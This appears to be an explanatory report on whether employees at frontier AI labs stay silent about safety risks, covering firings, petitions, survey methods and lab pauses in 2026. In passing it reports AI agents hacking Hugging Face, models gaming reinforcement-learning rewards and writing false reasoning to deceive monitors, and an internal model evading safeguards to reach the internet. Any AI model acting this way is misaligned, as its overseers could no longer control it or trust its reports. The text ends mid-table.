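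OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduced, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The researchers gave a different account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that examined how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was her access to an executive's inbox, which she said she had once needed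 for work and had been unable to get IT to remove.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but Korbak and Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which gave them more contact with outsiders than most staff had and more chances to break a rule about information. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats people who handle information the same way but never criticise the company, and nobody outside OpenAI has that evidence. OpenAI has not publicly explained the further breach, and the three say it never explained to them in writing what they had mishandled.

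Even if OpenAI is right about all three, the firings can discourage others. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was forbidden may avoid talking to METR at all. In their letter, the researchers warned that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture, and they asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

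### Costs that leave few records

AI companies may also have put pressure on people who support whistleblowers. In 2025, AIWI ran a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. No company has publicly admitted sending the letter, and AIWI hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to the whole campaign or to something narrower, such as how AIWI contacted staff.

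Penalties milder than dismissal are hard to document. A manager can stop inviting a critic to meetings, or move her to a less important project, without recording why, and a recruiter can have doubts about her without telling her. There is very little public evidence that this happens at AI labs. Wang said she had heard that people inside OpenAI were spreading vague rumours to discredit her and her colleagues, but that is a second-hand claim from one side of a dispute.

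Whole teams can lose influence too. OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in under two years, according to AIWI. Platformer describes a pattern at large technology companies: executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, some members speak out, and the company then breaks up the team. On this account, the team loses much of its influence before anyone speaks out, and that loss is one reason members do, so a team's closure is weak evidence that the company was punishing them for it.

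The clearest case of lasting damage in AIWI's collection is that of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but still has no job. Employers may be avoiding him because he was a whistleblower, though one case can't establish that. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and did not ask the companies for their side, so the collection can't show how often whistleblowers suffer.

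Anonymity may not protect employees from these consequences. One of AIWI's cases is a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. A company has legitimate reasons to look for leaks, but the same tool would also find whistleblowers.

### Critics who stayed employed

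Many critics have done well. Nanda still works at DeepMind, according to AIWI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, Gebru founded a research institute, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, and their company's listing has made them extremely rich.

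The labs compete for people with rare skills, which protects a well-known researcher far more than it protects a junior engineer or someone in human resources. The job market also seems to favour critics who are still willing to build AI. Leike and Anthropic's founders objected to how OpenAI was developing AI and then helped to develop it elsewhere, so their success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone who wants all the labs to stop.

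The effect on promotions is harder to trace because companies rarely explain why they promoted one person and passed over another. Hubinger, the best-placed open critic in September 2026, already had a senior job leading Anthropic's alignment work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that the labs were gambling with people's lives and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Outsiders can't easily see whether this has since affected his standing. His position was also fairly close to his employer's, since Amodei called for a slower pace only days later.

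Signing the July petition seems to have been fairly safe. According to thezvi, Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier labs. She is the only signatory whose dismissal has been widely reported. But one name on such a long list attracts little attention, and signing is much milder than disputing the design of the next model or talking at length to outside investigators.

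Korbak had gone further than most in criticizing OpenAI, and in September he still had his job. Shortly before the company fired him, he wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what it did, and very happy that it allowed him to say so.

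## What lab employees say in private and in public

Korbak published his complaints about OpenAI under his own name. Other employees shared theirs only in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and until September 2026 outsiders rarely learned what they said. The evidence has improved since then, but most of it comes from people who chose to speak, who may differ from those who didn't.

### The group chat goes public

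Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

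Coxon was describing a mild form of preference falsification, in which people choose softer words for what they believe. This applies less to Amodei, who had already said publicly that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, than to people who had discussed the risks only in general terms.

Soon afterward, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat with colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now," according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. Another employee wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing.

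The people in that chat knew that the others agreed with them, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance. Most of the silent employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed also thought their coworkers knew about the problem. But people choose whom they chat with, so a group of worried friends can easily come to believe that everybody is worried. In that chat, "we've all" might have meant thirty people at a company of more than 5,000.

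Coxon had called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The colleagues who publicly agreed with him did so without resigning. They included Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Marks wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. At OpenAI, the safety researcher Julie Steele said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote he was worried AI would "kill us all".

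Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July petition by name, according to the launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Within about six weeks they moved from a mild joint statement to much stronger individual ones, as the threshold model would predict.

They also had new reasons to worry. Nine of the dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. IBTimes UK reported that Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, thought attitudes among the lab staff he knew had begun to shift in June, when internal tests showed models becoming more capable and more persistent. Coxon called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. New evidence and the example of colleagues probably both mattered, but nobody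 has separated their effects.

Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist or extreme. He doesn't work at a lab, so his account is second-hand. But it fits what Milliken and colleagues found in ordinary offices, where more people feared being labeled negatively than feared losing their job.

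Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a set of interviews called From Inside in September 2026. The interviews include the claim that labs celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. If so, researchers could learn what their company values without anyone being punished. Most companies also praise salespeople more than compliance staff, but the difference matters more at a lab if the people who get less praise are trying to prevent a catastrophe. However, Palisade itself warns about losing control of AI, so the people who agreed to talk to it were probably more worried than their colleagues.

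### Who is more afraid

Marks also wrote that, in general, the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are.

Marks may be right for several reasons. Senior researchers may see more of what unreleased models can do. Many of them joined the field when few people were interested in superintelligence unless they were worried about it, so they may already have been worried when they joined. Or they may be no more worried than anyone else, but have less to lose by admitting it. Marks leads a safety team and presumably knows senior safety researchers best, so his impression may not hold for senior people in sales or engineering.

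On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources who knew of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Several employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared the executives would put profit ahead of safety, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Coxon said that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). An executive who reasons like this can be as frightened as any employee and still look reckless to one who wants to stop.

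Sources in the November report said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their unreleased models to the public, and gave two technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models become better at earning them by cheating. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning than earlier ones did, or write out false reasoning that will satisfy whoever is monitoring them. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Both companies told Axios that they were prepared to delay releases.

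Keeping a model inside the company would not help much with either problem. It would protect the public from misuse, but a model that deceives its monitors can do so just as well when only employees use it.

Axios's two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few for estimating staff opinion. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them in July, according to LinkedIn profiles, so even if every source worked at one of the two, Axios spoke to less than 0.2% of the staff. People who think everything is fine also seldom contact a reporter. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, including over whether they should train new models at all, but it is poor evidence that "many" employees are worried.

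Journalists had been reporting lab employees' concerns for years. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report. One of its co-authors called the level of concern among lab workers "difficult to overstate". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that by June 2025 at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in one week of February 2026, an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. Most of the named critics had been people leaving their jobs until September, when several current employees spoke just as bluntly.

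Sceptics reply that frightening statements are good for business. That seems an unlikely motive for Coxon, who left with no Anthropic shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI. It is more reasonable to suspect the companies. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. But a company can campaign against a rule that its own researchers would welcome, so its lobbying doesn't show whether the researchers mean what they say.

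### The case against a taboo

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has offered a more mundane explanation of why lab staff don't talk much about extinction. In an online discussion before OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues, he wrote that most people there treat the work as a job and care about their pay, their families and whether their coworkers are pleasant. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions on the future of delivery drones, and saw no reason to expect much more from employees of an AI company.

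OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year since he joined. New employees from Google or Amazon tended to stick together and keep the habits of their old company. Getting thousands of such people to agree about anything takes constant effort. That difficulty is enough to explain why they haven't settled a philosophical disagreement about the end of the world, even without a taboo on discussing it.

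Gao agreed that there was a selection effect. He wrote that many people who take the risk of extinction seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often become so stressed that they leave. He said most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Leopold Aschenbrenner was the only person he could think of whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he thought that case was complicated because others had gone just as far and kept their jobs.

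Growth alone can quickly change a company's average opinion. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 20% of whom are seriously worried about superintelligence, and it doubles in size every year. If 5% of new hires are worried, and nobody leaves or changes their mind, the worried share falls to 12.5% after one year and about 9% after two.

| Year | Staff | Worried staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
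| 1 | 2,000 | 250 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 350 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 550 | 6.9% |

The number of worried people nearly triples, so their group chats get busier, but each of them meets fewer colleagues who agree. An employee who has been there from the start could easily conclude that people have become afraid to speak.

Someone in the same discussion fairly objected that a company can filter out people with strong views on safety without firing anyone or intending to. Its reputation may keep worried applicants away, and worried employees may feel sidelined until they quit. "Sidelined" can mean that a manager gave someone less to do because of her opinions, or that she worked on a problem the company cared less about. To tell which, an outsider would have to compare her with an equally able colleague who worked on the same problem and never criticised anything.

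Gao is a credible witness because he is not complacent. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that when he signed the July petition, he wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that people had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Someone with those opinions would have good reason to complain of a taboo if he had met one. But because he speaks so freely, he may have trouble noticing what his more timid colleagues are afraid of.

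An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable gave a similar account in 2025. This person thought the world's approach to AI was incredibly reckless and that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. They regularly said so inside the company and felt that doing so hadn't hurt them much socially. They kept working on new models because they thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. They did not assume that staff at other labs could be as frank.

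A few people may build AI because they think superintelligent systems would deserve the future more than people do. Qureshi recounts that the journalist Jasmine Sun met one man with this view. Sun has interviewed AI researchers off the record, and though some of them think their technology might kill everyone, she doesn't believe the man's view is common in the labs. Anyone who does hold it would not see a high risk as a reason to slow down.

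Gao's description and the Anthropic group chat can both be accurate. A tenth of a company's staff can be terrified, know one another and talk about it every day while the rest focus on their ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have different cultures.

### Should safety researchers say it in public?

In 2025, people who work on AI safety argued online about whether lab employees should publicly oppose the race to superintelligence. One critic outside the labs, who had written a book in favour of a halt, thought politicians were confused about the danger partly because lab staff so seldom said they would rather everyone stopped, including themselves. Several elected officials had responded with this confusion. The critic thought that even twelve respected people at one lab could make it normal to say so there.

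A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. The researcher thought that a ban was politically unachievable, and that alignment was not so hard that survival depended on one. A few more people speaking out would add little, because Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had already given the same warning. The researcher would have been shocked to see more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees call for a stop. Someone who had joined a lab to make it safer might also lose influence by embarrassing it, and the researcher thought a persuasive memo to colleagues would do more good than a podcast appearance.

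The same researcher explained how a large company controls what its staff say in public. It lets people give interviews if it trusts them not to make headlines by saying something shocking about safety. Its press office often demands the right to edit a podcast before release. Staff learn to make alarming points in jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre. An employee who kept saying that the whole race was crazy would probably stop getting permission for interviews. The researcher thought the company might fire only someone who ignored repeated instructions, and perhaps not even then.

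This could produce much of the gap that Coxon described without anyone threatening an employee. A bank or a drug company would treat press interviews the same way. But after hearing from a series of calm, careful safety researchers, the public may conclude that the people closest to the technology are calm about it. The DeepMind researcher conceded that listeners could draw wrong conclusions from such interviews, but thought they were worth that risk. The critic disagreed, arguing that safety researchers who are allowed to describe their work only if they never call the situation insane are lending the lab respectability, and would do better to resign and give that as the reason.

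The two sides disagree about how much public statements change compared with quiet influence inside a lab. In 2025 neither had much evidence. Coxon's resignation now gives the critic some, since a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months got the attention of Congress. The benefits of internal influence are hard to compare with this, because when it works, outsiders see only the result, such as a model that was tested a little longer.

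Much of the disagreement was also sincere. An OpenAI employee who opposed both a ban and a pause joined the discussion to support Gao's right to speak his mind. The DeepMind researcher asked readers not to conclude that lab staff were corrupt without first considering that the staff might just disagree with them.

### What the July petition measures

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". "The frontier" here means AI research done by AI systems. They said the project was needed because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

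The statement's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it.

Signatures had reached 1,224 by the next day, 1,324 when the blogger Simon Willison wrote about it in early August, and 1,386 in Infobae's later count. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer, and thezvi reproduced his figures.

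| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Wang's guess that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of frontier lab staff would mean that the labs employed only 14,000 to 17,000 people in total. She may have been counting only technical staff, which would be sensible because researchers' opinions of alignment are more informative than recruiters'. The DeepMind share is probably too high because some of the people who signed as Google employees work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

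The 96% who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree. Some hadn't heard of the petition in its first hours, some never sign anything, and some may have been afraid. The signatories weren't necessarily all worried, either. At Anthropic, the chief executive had signed and the company had given its approval, so an ambitious employee might have thought it wise to sign. The difference between 9.8% at Anthropic and 3.3% at OpenAI could therefore reflect more worry at Anthropic, less fear of speaking, or more pressure to agree with the boss.

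Of the original 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter had hidden their names. Voicing a concern about AI under one's own name had evidently become much easier, though the 2026 statement was also far milder and did not criticize any employer. It is more surprising that so many people still wanted anonymity for a request that their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed. They might have been thinking of their visas, their next employers or strangers on the internet.

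The published list begins with chief scientists and founders, so it probably isn't in the order people signed. It therefore can't show whether the petition spread like one of Granovetter's cascades.

People also signed for very different reasons, and The Decoder observed that their comments on the petition's website show that they disagree. In the comments thezvi collected, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Neel Nanda of DeepMind thought that having the option was "obviously good".

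Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement still played down the danger. He argued that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make an ordinary reader think of models breaking out of a test environment, when some signatories were thinking of the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because any stronger sentence would have lost signatures.

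Both are right about how such a letter works. The organisers look for a statement that many people can accept, so the number of signatures measures support only for that statement. More than 1,000 lab employees want the option of slowing down, but the petition doesn't show whether 50 or 500 of them want to use it now, so the DeepMind researcher's prediction from 2025 has not been tested.

A petition can still be useful to the people who sign it. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another open letter, on limits to military AI, because they thought officials were trying to divide the companies. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were describing pluralistic ignorance between the companies, which they were trying to end by listing their names.

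### Asking everyone

A survey can reach employees who would not sign a letter or call a reporter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative designed one with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use.

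An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying respondents. AIWI uses controlled invitations, trivial questions only an insider could answer, and a check for contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that, to catch fakes, it monitors metadata on how respondents complete the survey. There may be a harmless explanation, but an employee frightened enough to need anonymity is likely to notice the discrepancy.

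Every question in the survey is optional, including the employer's name, and AIWI does not compare or rank companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but it also makes the survey a poor way to tell whether silence is worse at OpenAI than at Anthropic. People with a bad experience have more reason to spend five minutes on it than people with nothing to report, so it will be better for identifying the kinds of obstacles employees face than for estimating how many face them.

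*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a widely repeated figure from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, that 82% of AI workers have kept quiet about a concern in a meeting. The figure deserves no weight until someone can check its sample and method.

### Counting opinions that nobody has to admit

Even in an anonymous survey, people may lie if they suspect that somebody could identify them. Political scientists get around this with a method called a list experiment, which measures opinions that people don't like to admit, such as racial prejudice. Nobody reveals whether they hold the opinion, but the researchers can still estimate how many people do.

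Suppose researchers invite all the staff of a lab and divide those who answer into two groups at random. The first group gets four harmless statements:

- I have worked at another AI company.
- I manage other people.
- I joined in the last twelve months.
- I usually work from the office.

People in the first group report only how many of four statements are true of them, not which ones. People in the second group do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "My company should stop training more capable models now, even if its rivals continue." If someone in the second group answers "three", neither her employer nor the researchers can tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

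Since the groups are random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to the average in both. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% of the staff agree with it. If only 12% agree when the researchers ask them directly, then about 18% of the staff hold the opinion but won't admit it, which is a direct measure of preference falsification.

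A third group could get a different fifth statement, that all AI companies should stop together. If people in that group agree with 2.5 statements on average, about 60% of staff agree with the fifth. Half of these people would support a joint halt but not a halt by their company alone, and the race argument would be the obvious explanation. A signature on a petition for "tools" doesn't show which of these opinions the signer holds.

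However, the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, and each group has 500 people, the margin of error on the 30% is about 12 percentage points, giving a range of 18% to 42%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about two points, but would measure only what they are willing to admit. Reducing the list experiment's margin to five points would take about 6,100 answers, which is more than the entire staff of Anthropic, so the method could never work for a small safety team.

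The harmless statements also need to be chosen carefully, because someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals her opinion. The list above makes this unlikely, since few people who joined in the last twelve months already manage others. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the rest. An employee who is shocked to see it might report a low number to be safe, which would make the hidden opinion look rarer than it is.

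A list experiment protects the employees who take part, but it will undercount the most frightened ones if they won't open a survey at all. It also can't measure how people's views affect who joins and stays at the labs unless the researchers ask former employees and people who turned down a job offer the same question.

The results would be much more useful if the researchers also directly asked each employee to guess what share of colleagues want the company to stop. If the average guess is 10% and the list experiment finds 30%, staff underestimate how common the view is (pluralistic ignorance), and publishing the result might be enough to get them talking. If the average guess is about 30%, they already know how common it is, as the people in the Anthropic group chat thought they did, and something else is keeping them quiet.

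## When AI companies went ahead and when they slowed down

Decisions are stronger evidence than opinions, because a company that delays a model gives something up. But the public record of these decisions usually includes only the date, the trigger and the executive who announced the decision. It seldom includes who argued for caution internally, and almost never who argued against it.

### OpenAI, November 2023

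On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its first duty was to humanity, not to investors. Its statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

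The evidence that the directors wanted to slow down is weak, though many people assumed they did. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, concern about safety was part of the motive, even though nobody was trying to delay a model.

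Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman was back by 22 November, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

Staff had been about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. But money doesn't fully explain why so many of them signed the letter. Leo Gao recalled that OpenAI was doubling in size every year. If so, about half the staff had joined in the previous twelve months and had few vested shares to sell, yet more than 90% of all staff signed.

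Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left and match their pay. Some people surely signed out of loyalty to Altman, but others may have signed out of loyalty to their colleagues or because they noticed who hadn't signed yet. In Granovetter's model, an employee who waits for 500 others to sign will then sign too, whatever she thinks of the chief executive.

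The board's failure to explain itself probably mattered most. Bloomberg reported that even Shear, who had no long history at OpenAI, threatened to leave unless the directors documented their reasons. If the directors had published Toner's complaints on the first day, many employees would still have signed the letter, but they could have weighed those complaints against their shares and their loyalty. Instead, according to the letter, the directors told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

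The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but no way to keep the staff, so they lost within a week. Any board that wants to stop a model has to consider whether the staff would leave. Staff who want to slow down could also threaten to leave, although it would be much harder to get 90% of them to agree.

### The pauses of summer 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The company gave up little by making the call, since it didn't stop any of its own work.

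OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run.

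OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published his warning about scaling three days later, on the same day that the company announced it had built an "automated research intern". Two days after that, Axios reported, OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof of a famous open problem in mathematics. Pachocki was open about his worries, so silence can't explain why OpenAI went ahead.

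Anthropic's models had also caused incidents during cybersecurity tests, though Amodei described them as less severe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Both companies stopped mainly the kind of work that had just gone wrong, and restarted it within weeks. Factories respond to accidents in much the same way, so a company can do this without having any view on superintelligence.

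### Pacing without halting

On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

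He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at a deal with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman agreed and said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He had already told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, The Irish Times reported. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But none of the endorsements included a rate of progress, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* pointed out.

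Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had delayed a model without endorsing pacing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive called for pacing in an essay. The release was consistent with the essay, which never asked companies to stop releasing models, and it shows that a company could support pacing and keep to its release schedule.

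OpenAI gave up more with its next two decisions. In September, an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, but gave no figure.

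Customers also have good reason to refuse an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody there had worried about extinction. By 6 November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which has a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to a headline in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

### The November proposals

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Altman backed him. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Pachocki thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and that progress in monitoring might not keep up.

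The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, a model at that level would be about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

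Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the −log(p) values add up to 105 for each. A model that splits the passage into 150 tokens scores 0.70 and has reached the window, while one that splits it into 125 scores 0.84 and seems far from it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, as long as both companies test their models on the same text.

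Other problems are harder to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought a simple version of the limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because companies could game it. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score poorly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledged that the measure misses advances after pretraining. He also didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, so the proposal hasn't yet required OpenAI to give up anything.

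Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is more concrete. He said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic went public, when a fall in the share price could no longer reduce the money the company had raised.

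Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. If it trained such a model every three months, the waits would add up to about 15% of the year, but researchers could presumably use the previous model in the meantime.

Later that day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while continuing to build smarter AI. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Amodei likewise says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. But thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Without a stated test, outsiders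 can't tell whether either company is close to stopping.

### The race as a game

The race argument could explain much of this without any fear or silence inside the companies. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 10% if one races and 15% if both race. Each company's payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of a catastrophe times the harm a catastrophe would do to that company.

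| The company | Its rival | Market share | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if the harm is 200 | Payoff if the harm is 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 50 | 2% | 46 | 41 |
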